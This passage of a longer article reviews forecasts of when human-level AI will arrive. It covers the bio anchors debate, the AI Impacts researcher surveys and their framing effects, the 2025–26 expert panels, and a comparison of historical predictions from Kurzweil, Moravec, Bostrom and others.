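Carl Shulman, a researcher who had earlier worked at MIRI, gave the main reply in a comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue. Over the history of AI, computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour devoted to the field had grown by only a few. He thought hardware explained more of the progress on plausible ways of dividing the credit. More computing power also helps researchers find better algorithms by letting them run more experiments. He thought a forecast should include labour and time as well, but should give hardware the most attention because it had changed the most.

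Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, doubted this. She asked whether any reasonable amount of extra computing would let older game-playing methods match AlphaGo, or a 1960s-style chatbot match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Mark Xu suggested a way to reconcile the two views. Each algorithm improves with more computing up to some limit, beyond which more helps little, and new algorithms mainly raise that limit. If researchers usually find the next algorithm soon after the hardware for it becomes affordable, computing power can predict progress even though no single algorithm could have produced it.

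Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, used chess to compare progress in hardware and software. With modern algorithms, a team could have won the 1995 computer chess championship on about a fiftieth of what the winner spent on computing. With modern hardware, it could have won on less than a thousandth. By that measure, hardware mattered more. But the old programs could not reach the standard of 2015 on any realistic amount of hardware, so for somebody looking forward from 1995, software mattered more. AI forecasters are also looking forward, which favours Yudkowsky, although Xu's account explains why hardware could still have been a good guide to the date.

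Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, defended the model by restating that it measures how much computation transformative AI would take if developers had only the methods of 2020. He thought 10³⁵ operations would probably be enough, and reported that Cotra gave this a 50 per cent chance. This definition answers the complaint that the first real AI will use other methods, because those methods count as reductions in the computation needed. It also makes the forecast depend heavily on how fast the reductions come, which Yudkowsky said nobody could plot.

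Alexander's review took a position between the two sides. He gave the brain comparison some weight because human inventions are often within a few orders of magnitude of their biological counterparts in efficiency, as cameras are with eyes. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), he credited Cotra with foreseeing the AI boom and the gains from larger models, but no longer considered a date in the 2050s plausible. Yudkowsky was therefore right that her forecast was too late. He was less accurate about scale, having suspected that a much larger GPT model trained by the existing method would level off "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". Models descended from GPT-3 have since gone far beyond that level, but developers also changed their training methods, so his exact prediction remains untested.

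### A median without a year

Yudkowsky's 2021 forecast is hard to score. He called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", fearing that any number he put into words would be worse than his intuition and bad for other people's mental health. He conceded only that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050". He had also bet the economist Bryan Caplan, not entirely seriously, at what Alexander describes as even odds on 2030.

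He denied that admitting uncertainty should push his median later. A forecaster who spread the probability so widely that the median lay 50,000 years away would sound extremely humble, but would be about 99 per cent sure that AI will not arrive in the next thousand years. Uncertainty is a reason to widen a distribution, but it does not determine where the median should be. This is correct, and it applies equally to someone whose median is early.

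*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and MIRI's president Nate Soares published in September 2025, also names no year. They say the outcome of building superintelligence with current methods is easy to predict, but when it will happen is hard to predict. In 2021 Yudkowsky advised people without special knowledge to adopt plans that work with no more than two years' warning. The book's main proposal is an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, meant to begin before anyone knows how much time is left.

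## The AI Impacts surveys: what changed when thousands of AI researchers were asked

While Yudkowsky was arguing against naming years, Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts were asking far more people for dates than anyone had before. They started from the earlier polls, whose exact questions AI Impacts had been cataloguing since 2015. The catalogue shows how loosely people used the phrase "human-level AI".

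Grace ran her own survey in 2016 with John Salvatier, Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. Grace, Dafoe and Evans were then affiliated with FHI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017) used a stricter version of Müller and Bostrom's definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The team kept the assumption that no major disruption would interrupt science and again asked how soon much more capable machines might follow. They changed almost everything else, including who answered, how they worded the questions and how they combined the replies.

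### Whom they asked, and about what

Müller and Bostrom had drawn two of their four groups from conferences they had organised or hosted. Grace and colleagues instead wrote to researchers who had published papers at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two leading conferences on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. The invitation offered payment but did not mention the survey's topic, so that people with strong opinions on the future of AI would have no special reason to reply.

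HLMI now meant that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A machine that could carry out most professions as well as a typical person would have met Müller and Bostrom's definition, but it would fail this one if it couldn't do plumbing or surgery, or if it cost more than the people it replaced. Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. They pointed out that, other things being equal, a stricter definition should produce later dates.

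They also asked about 32 narrower achievements, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel, and about particular jobs. The 2016 respondents gave even odds that machines would translate languages as well as a person by 2024, write a high-school essay by 2026, drive a truck by 2027, write a bestseller by 2049 and work as a surgeon by 2053. People could check many of these forecasts within a decade. Armstrong and Sotala had recommended asking for forecasts of this kind, but earlier polls had seldom done so.

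### Turning three answers into a curve

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half named the years by which HLMI would be 10, 50 and 90 per cent likely, and the other half gave the probability that it would arrive within certain numbers of years. To combine the two sets, Grace and colleagues turned each person's answers into a curve showing the probability of HLMI by every future year. They could not take the median answer to each question, as Müller and Bostrom had, because they had worded the question in two ways.

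They chose the gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers. The probability that HLMI arrives within t years is

F(t) = ∫₀ᵗ s^(k−1) e^(−s/θ) ds ÷ (Γ(k) θ^k).

The shape k controls how slowly the probability builds up at first, the scale θ stretches the curve over more or fewer years, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1.

Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10 per cent chance within 5 years, 50 per cent within 20 and 90 per cent within 50. These were the median answers in the 2023 survey, according to Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The analyst looks for the k and θ that make the following sum as small as possible:

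(F(5) − 0.1)² + (F(20) − 0.5)² + (F(50) − 0.9)².

The best values are about k = 1.6 and θ = 15.5 years. The resulting curve also gives probabilities for years the respondent never mentioned.

| Years after the survey | Respondent's answer | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 9.4% |
| 10 | – | 24% |
| 20 | 50% | 50.3% |
| 40 | – | 82% |
| 50 | 90% | 89.5% |

This fit is good, but a gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot match every set of three answers exactly. Adamczewski found one respondent who thought an event 90 per cent likely within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave 99.98 per cent. He replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that matched all three answers exactly, and the combined forecast hardly changed.

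Grace and colleagues combined the curves by taking the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. If a second respondent gives HLMI a 30 per cent chance within 20 years and 50 per cent within 40, the pair's combined forecast is about 40 per cent within 20 years and about two-thirds within 40. It reaches 50 per cent somewhere between 20 and 40 years.

A confident minority affects the mean more than the median. If one researcher in five were certain that HLMI was less than four years away and the rest were certain that it was a century away, the mean probability for the next four years would be 20 per cent and the median would be zero. Adamczewski preferred the median, mainly for convenience, and had very little confidence that it was an improvement.

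The curves also changed how "never" answers were handled. Müller and Bostrom had left them out of their averages, which made their latest dates too early. In 2023 the analysts included them by recording "never" as 100 million years. But every gamma curve eventually reaches 100 per cent, so it still misrepresents someone who thinks HLMI has only a 70 per cent chance of ever arriving.

### Four surveys between 2016 and 2023

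Grace's group repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with almost the same questions. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a related survey from 2019. Zhang and Dafoe, who had helped with the first survey, also worked on this one.

| Survey | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2019 (looser definition) | 2,652 | 524 | 20% | 2060 |
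| 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |

The 2022 figure is from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the last two surveys, rounds it to 2060.

Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast date for HLMI barely moved, from 2061 to 2059, so the wait fell from 45 years to 37. An old complaint about forecasters is that they always place HLMI the same number of years away. If AI researchers had done that, their date would have moved to about 2067.

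The 2019 result is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues defined HLMI as machines that could together do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This is easier than outperforming people at every task, so it should have produced an earlier date. They also pooled the answers differently, taking the median shape and median scale of the individual curves. When they applied this method to the 2016 data, they got 2058. The 2019 date was 2060, two years later despite the easier target. Either researchers had become slightly more cautious or they paid little attention to the definition.

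Zhang and colleagues also put the original question again to the people who had answered it in 2016, which nobody had done before in a poll about AI. They could match both answers for 49 people. The group's forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people the change could easily have been chance.

The date by which respondents gave HLMI an even chance then moved more than a decade earlier in about fourteen months. In October 2023, they gave it an even chance within 24 years and a 10 per cent chance by 2027. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November. Researchers had changed their minds, and the shift was not a result of widening the survey from two conferences to six publication venues, since respondents from the original two conferences gave very similar answers to everyone else.

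The researchers' expectations for narrower achievements changed much less. Of the forecasts for the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year. It is odd that they revised their dates for particular tasks so little but brought forward the date for all tasks by twelve years or more. A likely reason is that they had more evidence for judging whether a machine could soon do a specific task, such as folding laundry, so a single year's news affected those answers less.

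Some differences between respondents were larger than this change over time. In 2016, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 30 years, while for those who had taken theirs in North America the figure was 74 years. The same pattern appeared in every later survey. Seniority and citation counts made little difference to the 2016 forecasts.

The new respondents mostly agreed with the most-cited authors surveyed by Müller and Bostrom about what would happen after HLMI. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that machines vastly better than people at every profession would exist within two years of HLMI, and a 60 per cent chance that they would exist within thirty. The most-cited authors had given 5 and 50 per cent.

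### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

The two wordings of the HLMI question ask for the same information. A person who thinks HLMI is 50 per cent likely within 20 years should answer "20 years" when given the probability and "50 per cent" when given the number of years. In all three of Grace's surveys, however, people's answers implied later dates when they were given years and asked for probabilities. In 2023 they gave HLMI a 50 per cent chance within 34 years with that wording, and within 17 years with the other.

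Adamczewski's figures for the unprocessed answers show the same framing effect. Respondents who were given fixed years put the chance of HLMI at a median of 10 per cent within 10 years, 30 per cent within 20 and 50 per cent within 40. The curve fitted above to the median answers from the other half of the sample gives 24, 50 and 82 per cent for the same dates. Respondents received one wording or the other at random, so the two halves should have held much the same beliefs.

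The wording with fixed probabilities may push people towards early dates, because asking when HLMI will be 90 per cent likely suggests that it will be at some point. Someone who doubts that has to reject the question by writing "never" or a huge number. Asking how likely HLMI is by a fixed year lets the same person write a small percentage. This wording may also bias answers, since someone with no firm opinion may give a low probability because 10 or 20 years sounds soon. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in earlier research on which wording produces more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two.

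This affects any comparison with FHI's polls, which used only the wording that produces earlier dates. The comparable figure from 2023 is 17 years, or 2040, rather than the published 2047. Müller and Bostrom's pooled median was also 2040, and the most-cited authors they polled said 2050. On this comparison, researchers in 2023 expected a much more demanding kind of machine at least as soon as researchers in 2013 had expected a less demanding one.

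### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

The wording of another question made an even larger difference. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about the "full automation of labor", defined as the point when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2116, 69 years later than the date for HLMI.

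The two dates are hard to reconcile. A job consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. Full automation should therefore become feasible no later than HLMI. Respondents made the same mistake in the earlier surveys, where the gap was 77 years in 2016 and more than a century in 2022.

The median answers that Adamczewski tabulated make the contradiction plainer.

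| Question in the 2023 survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

Grace and colleagues wrote that they did not know what caused the gap, but they noted two differences between the questionnaires. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science. Respondents who were asked about all occupations had first estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated.

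The assumption about disruption can hardly explain a seventy-year gap, unless respondents thought a collapse of science very likely. The sequence of jobs is a more plausible cause. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work and then tried to think of something harder has specific obstacles in mind, while the phrase "every task" doesn't bring any particular task to mind. The answers about single jobs support this. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to beat people at every task within 30 years, but did not expect machines to be able to replace AI researchers for 109 years.

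To estimate when AI would reach human ability without asking for predictions, Robin Hanson informally asked around ten AI experts how far their own subfields had come towards it in the previous twenty years. Most said 10 per cent or less, and at that rate the wait would be roughly two centuries. Grace's surveys included a similar question, and in 2023 the median projection was 19 years. Hanson's long estimate therefore seems to have reflected his small sample, or the state of the field when he asked, more than his method.

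Readers of the survey have mostly quoted the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at twenty articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for human-level performance. Six reported only the figure for tasks, and the seventh also gave the figure for occupations. He proposed combining the two questions, with equal weight, into one forecast, which gives a 20 per cent chance by 2048, 50 per cent by 2073 and 80 per cent by 2103.

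That would stop people from choosing whichever date they liked, but 2073 is a compromise between two inconsistent sets of answers, and perhaps few respondents believe it. Surveying more people would not help either, because the large 2023 sample gave a precise estimate of the average answer to each question, but the answers to different questions still disagreed as much as ever.

### Objections and replies

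In 2023, 85 per cent of the researchers who received an invitation did not take part, and their opinions might have differed from those of the researchers who did. Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the response rate was normal. A review of 199 online surveys had found a median rate of 26 per cent, and about 10 per cent was typical for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025 had a response rate of 4 per cent.

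To check whether the sample was representative, Grace's group also looked up the public profiles of many people who had not replied. Women were about two-thirds as likely as the average researcher to take part, and people who had studied in Asia were 84 per cent as likely. Because the researchers from Asia expected HLMI earlier, correcting for their under-representation would bring the date forward slightly. Enthusiasts did not dominate the sample, as only 7.6 per cent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people.

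This is a far better test for selection bias than Müller and Bostrom's, which relied on three reluctant replies. But it cannot rule out that, among people of the same sex, country and seniority, those who find such questions silly ignored the invitation.

Critics have also suspected that the organisers attract respondents who worry about AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* disputed another 2023 result, the median respondent's 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Grace answered that respondents who had hardly ever thought about the social effects of advanced AI gave the same median. In 2022 she had also compared invitations that had the logos of Oxford, FHI, MIRI and AI Impacts with invitations that had none, and saw no systematic difference in response rates. There was also a suspicion that the survey was meant to please its funders,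 who included Open Philanthropy. Grace replied that money for this kind of work was easy to find and that much of the survey's money went to the respondents, at 50 dollars each.

In the 2023 survey, 206 people gave impossible answers in which the probability of something happening by a given date fell as the date got later, such as 30 per cent within ten years but 20 per cent within twenty. The analysts dropped 555 of nearly 18,000 answers for this reason. They also corrected answers that gave a calendar year, such as 2033, where the question asked for a number of years. Removing about 3 per cent of the answers is unlikely to have changed the results much. The inconsistencies between wordings are more serious, and no check on individual answers could find them, because each person saw only one version.

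The most basic objection is that knowing how to build AI does not make researchers good at predicting it. The 2017 paper cited a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which political experts predicted events less accurately than crude statistical extrapolation. Grace and colleagues hoped that AI forecasts might be more accurate, because progress in many technologies has been regular over long periods and because averaging many guesses cancels some individual errors. In the later paper they were more cautious, writing that the wide disagreement and the framing effects were both signs that respondents were not accurate forecasters.

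Grace's remaining defence is that governments have to act on some guess about the future of AI, and the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of a few officials. That is a good reason to run the survey, but it doesn't make 2047 more than a rough figure, and Grace did not claim that it was.

People with proven forecasting skill have not obviously predicted AI progress better than AI researchers. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting political and economic events, had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

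### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, and in late 2025 Grace said the results were "coming soon". Meanwhile, the Forecasting Research Institute had begun monthly surveys of a standing panel of computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), aimed to record what people expected and why.

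In April and May 2026 the panel forecast when AGI would arrive. AGI was defined as a system that outperforms 90 per cent of human professionals on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert thought it 80 per cent likely that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that most panellists would agree by then, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median date was 2047.

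The date of 2050 leaves out the 20 per cent chance that the panel never agrees this century. For the overall probability to reach 50 per cent, the probability conditional on agreement this century must be 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5 per cent, halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065. Their unconditional median is therefore around 2057, ten years later than the 2023 survey's date for HLMI, although the machine the panel would judge, unlike HLMI, would not have to do physical work or be cheaper than people.

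The panel's date was no earlier, even though three more years of rapid progress should have made it so. One reason may be that the panel included people from outside AI research. Another is that the question concerns agreement among experts, who may keep arguing for years after a machine meets the definition.

Questions about what other panellists will say can also mislead readers. In an earlier round, panellists estimated what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios as the best match for AI in 2030. The blogger titotal objected in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the institute had reported these shares as probabilities. A forecaster might be certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose the fastest scenario, and therefore certain that most would not. The institute revised its report.

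The panel has also underestimated results on tests of AI ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a set of hard programming problems on which the median expert expected the best AI to score 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent on one recent set of the problems. The organisers question the same people repeatedly, so they can see how opinions change. Among experts who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the share who thought AI's impact by 2040 would most likely match that of electricity rose from 38 to 53 per cent.

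Other groups gave much earlier dates. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026, forecasters on the forecasting website Metaculus gave AGI a 25 per cent chance by 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by 2033. Participants in a 2025 exercise, described in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, gave a median date of 2030 for machines better than people at every cognitive task.

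Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that participants who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as those who expected it later, so short-term accuracy has not yet shown which group to believe. Forecasters can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about how much work will remain after machines pass the tests.

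Employees of AI companies may expect the fastest progress of all. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91 per cent of surveyed staff at the AI company Anthropic, and 39 per cent of surveyed American adults, expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. The median participant at the AGI-09 conference had given Nobel-quality science an even chance by 2045. Like the AGI researchers in earlier polls, the staff may be more optimistic because they know more about AI or because optimists are more likely to join the field.

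## The forecasts side by side

The table is ordered roughly from the easiest target to the hardest. A survey's central date is the year by which respondents gave a 50% chance of success.

| Forecaster | Year | Target | Method | Central date | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 1998 | "hardware capacity for human-equivalent artificial intelligence" | Hardware extrapolation | 2004 to 2024 | Range from two brain estimates and two doubling times |
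| Kurzweil | 2001 | "one Human Brain capability" for 1,000 dollars | Hardware extrapolation | About 2023 | None |
| Moravec | 1998 | "100 million MIPS to match human brain power" in home computers | Hardware extrapolation | Before 2030 | None |
| Kurzweil, in *A Wager on the Turing Test* | 2002 | "pass the Turing test" | Hardware trend and brain research | By 2029 | None |
| AGI-09 participants | 2009 | Passing the Turing test | Survey of 21 | 2040 | 10% by 2020, 90% by 2075 |
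| Moravec | 1998 | Machines that "interact as intelligently as any human on any subject" | Extrapolation of past progress | By about 2048 | None |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | "full human brain emulations" | Engineering roadmap | Before 2050 | Holds only if a certain level of detail is enough |
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | "most human professions at least as well as a typical human" | Survey, 170 responses | 2040 (most-cited authors: 2050) | 10% by 2022, 90% by 2075 |
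| Muehlhauser | 2015 | 95% of occupations at the level of the median worker | Review of the evidence | None | 70% interval of 10 to 120 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2011 | "virtually all cognitive tasks" | Survey of 35 | 2050 | 10% by 2028, 90% by 2150 |
| Grace and colleagues | 2016, 2023 | "every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Surveys of 352 and 2,778 | 2061, then 2047 | 10% by 2027 (2023 survey) |
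| Bostrom | 1998 | "superhuman artificial intelligence" | Hardware extrapolation and a guess about neuroscience | By 2033 | Under 50%, added in 2008 |
| Yudkowsky | 2002 | The Singularity | His own ideas for building AI | 2008 to 2015 | Outer range of 2005 to 2020 |
| Kurzweil, as summarised by AI Impacts | 2005 | "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability" | Hardware extrapolation | 2045 | None |

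### Differences of definition

Bostrom forecast a supercomputer capable of 10¹⁴ operations per second between 2004 and 2008. Moravec forecast the same speed before 2030, but in a home computer, so the two dates don't conflict. Moravec described the supercomputer as a "twenty-million-dollar asset" and wanted a machine for about 1,000 dollars, which is 20,000 times cheaper. Closing that gap takes 14.3 doublings of price-performance, or about 21 years at 18 months per doubling. Adding 21 years to 2008, the date Bostrom calculated for that doubling time, gives 2029.

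In his 2015 review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser found that forecasters rarely defined their targets precisely enough for anyone to combine their dates. He proposed a stricter test for HLMI, in which the machine must be able to do 95 per cent of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics at least as well as the median person paid to do each job. It may have up to six months of training and cost up to 10,000 times as much as the worker.

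Changing any of these numbers can change the forecast date. The cost limit is so high that a machine could meet it and still be too expensive for almost every employer. If computing accounts for the whole cost, price-performance would have to double another 13.3 times before the machine cost no more than the worker. That would take 13 to 27 years at 12 to 24 months per doubling. Grace and colleagues required machines to be cheaper than people, so their respondents could have agreed with Muehlhauser about the technology and still named a date decades later.

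Muehlhauser suggested different settings for different purposes. Someone studying unemployment might ask about AI that can do 70 per cent of occupations at human cost, with a year of training. Someone worried about losing control of AI might ask only about jobs such as AI research, computer security and intelligence analysis, and require AI to match the top tenth of workers, whatever the cost. He also pointed out that by the time a machine reached human level in the last required occupation, it would probably be far better than people at many of the others.

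### How much the order explains

The easier targets largely have earlier dates, as they would if the forecasters all expected the same future and dated different points in it. The dates for hardware equal to the brain run from 2004 to 2030, and those for the Turing test are 2029 and 2040. For most professions they are 2040 and 2050, and for every task 2047 and 2061. Alexander Kruel's interviews of 2011 and 2012 also fit this pattern. He asked about a machine roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, which leaves out most physical work, and AI Impacts gives the median answer as 2035.

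Forecasters who dated several targets provide a better test of how much the choice of target matters, because each set of dates comes from the same person. Kurzweil allowed about nine years between cheap brain-equivalent hardware and a machine passing the Turing test. Moravec allowed roughly twenty years between the hardware and the point when humans would lose their last advantages. The AGI-09 participants put fifteen years between a machine with a third-grade child's abilities and one that could do Nobel-quality science. The hardware date Kurzweil gave in 2001 and the 2016 survey's date for machines that can do every task are 38 years apart. Judging by the smaller gaps, the difficulty of the targets explains perhaps half of that difference.

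Several forecasts don't follow the pattern of later dates for harder targets. Bostrom in 1998 and Yudkowsky in 2002 chose harder targets than most of the survey organisers did, but gave earlier dates. In a 2005 survey, Bainbridge asked when people would have the computing power and knowledge to build machines "functionally equivalent to the human brain". The median answer was 2085, later than any date in the table, although few people would call that target harder than doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When surveyed at AGI conferences, people gave 2040 both for passing the Turing test, in the 2009 survey, and for handling most professions, in the 2012 survey. Müller and Bostrom thought a machine that met their 2012 definition would very likely pass the Turing test as well, so the later target was the harder one.

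The order also cannot explain disagreement among people who answered the same question. The most-cited authors' dates for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI had a standard deviation of 110 years. A few very late answers inflate that figure, but the middle half of the 2011 respondents' answers still spanned forty years. Some respondents may have understood the question differently, but a gap of decades between two leading researchers is probably a real disagreement about AI.

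### Converting brain estimates into years

Kurzweil's 2001 estimate of the brain's computing power, 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, is 200 times Moravec's 10¹⁴. That is a difference of 7.6 doublings (log₂ 200), so on the same price trend, computers would reach Kurzweil's figure about 8 years after Moravec's if each doubling takes 12 months, and about 15 years after if each takes 24.

Kurzweil nevertheless gave the earlier hardware date, partly because he expected the calculations in a brain-like network to cost at least 100 times less than ordinary computing. That saving cancels 6.6 of the 7.6 doublings. He also expected faster progress. In 1999, $1,000 bought a little over 300 MIPS. From there, ordinary price-performance would have to double about every 15 months to meet Kurzweil's date, and about every 20 months to meet Moravec's.

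The same conversion works for any difference in the computing required or the price allowed.

| What differs | Factor | Doublings | Years at 12 months each | Years at 24 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's and Moravec's brain estimates | 200 | 7.6 | 8 | 15 |
| Bostrom's upper and lower brain estimates | 1,000 | 10.0 | 10 | 20 |
| Muehlhauser's cost limit and a human wage | 10,000 | 13.3 | 13 | 27 |
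| Moravec's supercomputer and home computer | 20,000 | 14.3 | 14 | 29 |
| Emulating a brain at level 4 and at level 6 | 10 million | 23.3 | 23 | 47 |

Bostrom noted that raising his upper estimate tenfold would delay the hardware by only three to five years, and Kurzweil wrote that errors of orders of magnitude would shift his prediction by "a relatively small number of years". Both were right about the estimates they were comparing, which differed by factors of hundreds or thousands. In the last row, however, the choice of emulation level can move the date by half a century. In the other rows, the choice of price affects the date at least as much as the size of the brain estimate does, although forecasters wrote far more about the brain.

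### The assumption about software

An error about how long software will take shifts a forecast by the same number of years, whereas exponential growth in computing power limits the effect of an error about hardware. Bostrom guessed in 1997 that the software would take fifteen years. If it had taken fifty, human-level AI would have come 35 years later than he guessed, however fast computers improved. For hardware to cause the same delay, with computing power doubling every 18 months, he would have had to underestimate the brain's computing power about ten-millionfold.

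Moravec and Kurzweil also disagreed mainly about software. Both expected cheap hardware equal to the brain in the 2020s. Moravec thought machines would be able to talk "as intelligently as any human on any subject" only once they had matched the last human strengths, by about 2048. A strict Turing test checks for nearly the same ability, and Kurzweil expected a machine to pass one by 2029, up to 19 years earlier.

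Kurzweil knew that critics would concentrate on the software. In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), he said that 1,000 dollars would buy enough computing by around 2020, and that "the controversy is focused on the algorithms". In Edge's *The Singularity*, he likewise called the software the more controversial half of his forecast. But the hardware forecast, which people accepted, could not be used to predict when the software would arrive.

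Muehlhauser gave hardware extrapolation "very little weight", partly for this reason. Most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck, and every allowance he had seen for its difficulty seemed to be based on intuition. He wrote that computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for years, but nobody could build a tiny robot that would find its own energy in the wild and cooperate with others to build a home. Estimates of the human brain's computing power also differed by many orders of magnitude, and better algorithms could make up for weaker computers.

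Muehlhauser's review cited a 2012 study by Mullins of past technology forecasts, which suggested that extrapolating measured trends was usually more accurate than asking experts. But that finding applies to trends in the thing being forecast, and Moravec and Kurzweil had measured only computing power, which is one ingredient of human-level AI. The review also cited a calculation from AI Impacts that, on Moravec's estimate, computing power equal to a brain's could already be rented for about three dollars an hour in 2015. That was far below a professional's wage, so a forecaster who accepted Moravec's estimate could no longer explain the absence of human-level AI by the price of hardware.

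### Is the agreement independent evidence?

Many of the dates for human-level AI fall between 2030 and 2050, but this agreement is weaker evidence because the sources did not reach their dates independently. Bostrom took his lower estimate of the brain's computing power from Moravec, and Kurzweil reused Moravec's analysis of the retina. Muehlhauser found it "a bit interesting" that the experts' dates matched the hardware extrapolations, but he thought Moravec's and Kurzweil's calculations might have strongly influenced what experts had said over the previous fifteen years. He presented this as an impression and had no measurement of the effect.

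The polls also drew on some of the same people. Müller and Bostrom mention a significant overlap between AGI-09 and the conference that FHI polled in 2011. In their own survey, several people belonged to more than one of the four groups. Each received one questionnaire, but the reply was counted once for every group, so the 170 responses may have come from fewer than 170 people. An informal poll of 888 people in 2007 had a median between 2030 and 2050, but its organiser, Bruce Klein, was then at the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. AI Impacts knew little about the respondents except that they were his acquaintances.

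The dates in MIRI's collection of published predictions were close to those in the surveys, but they also came from a small circle of people. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 predictions in the cleaned collection by origin. The earliest AI scientists made five of them, before 1971. Another 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who had gathered in the 1990s, many of them on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat, and 23 came from Kruel's interviews. Together these make up 46 of the 65, about 70 per cent.

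Kruel's interviewees were a varied group, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. But most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website MIRI had created, and Yudkowsky was one of the futurists on the mailing lists. MIRI's contractors had collected the predictions that were easiest for them to find, and Muehlhauser thought that people with contacts in machine learning might have collected a fairly different set.

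Shared influences greatly reduce the value of a large sample. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of r, averaging n answers is only as good as averaging n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 170 answers are worth about three independent ones. Nobody knows the real correlation, but even a modest one would make the number of respondents a poor guide to how reliable the result is.

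Forecasters could also agree without influencing one another. Muehlhauser suggested that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to place it 10 to 50 years away. An earlier date seems unreasonable when nobody can see how to build the technology, and a later one seems overconfident. Someone who did this between 1998 and 2013 would have named a year between 2008 and 2063. In the table, every forecast of human-level AI made in that period falls in that range, including Yudkowsky's.

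People outside this circle often gave later dates. At Dartmouth's AI@50 conference in 2006, whose guests included all the living participants of the field's founding workshop, 82 per cent of respondents chose "more than 50 years" or "never". Bainbridge's respondents, few of whom worked in AI, had a median of 2085. The machine learning researchers surveyed in 2016 gave a date of 2061, although their target was harder. The 2023 survey's date of 2047 falls between 2030 and 2050, but its respondents had seen ChatGPT, which gave them evidence the earlier forecasters lacked.

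The agreement around 2030 to 2050 therefore adds little to the best single survey. In 2015 Muehlhauser thought the best was the survey of the most-cited authors, which had a median of 2050, because the others had mostly polled people from outside AI, enthusiasts for human-level AI, or whoever was available. He still considered expert opinion weakly informative, because the experts could have agreed that HLMI was at least a century away but did not.

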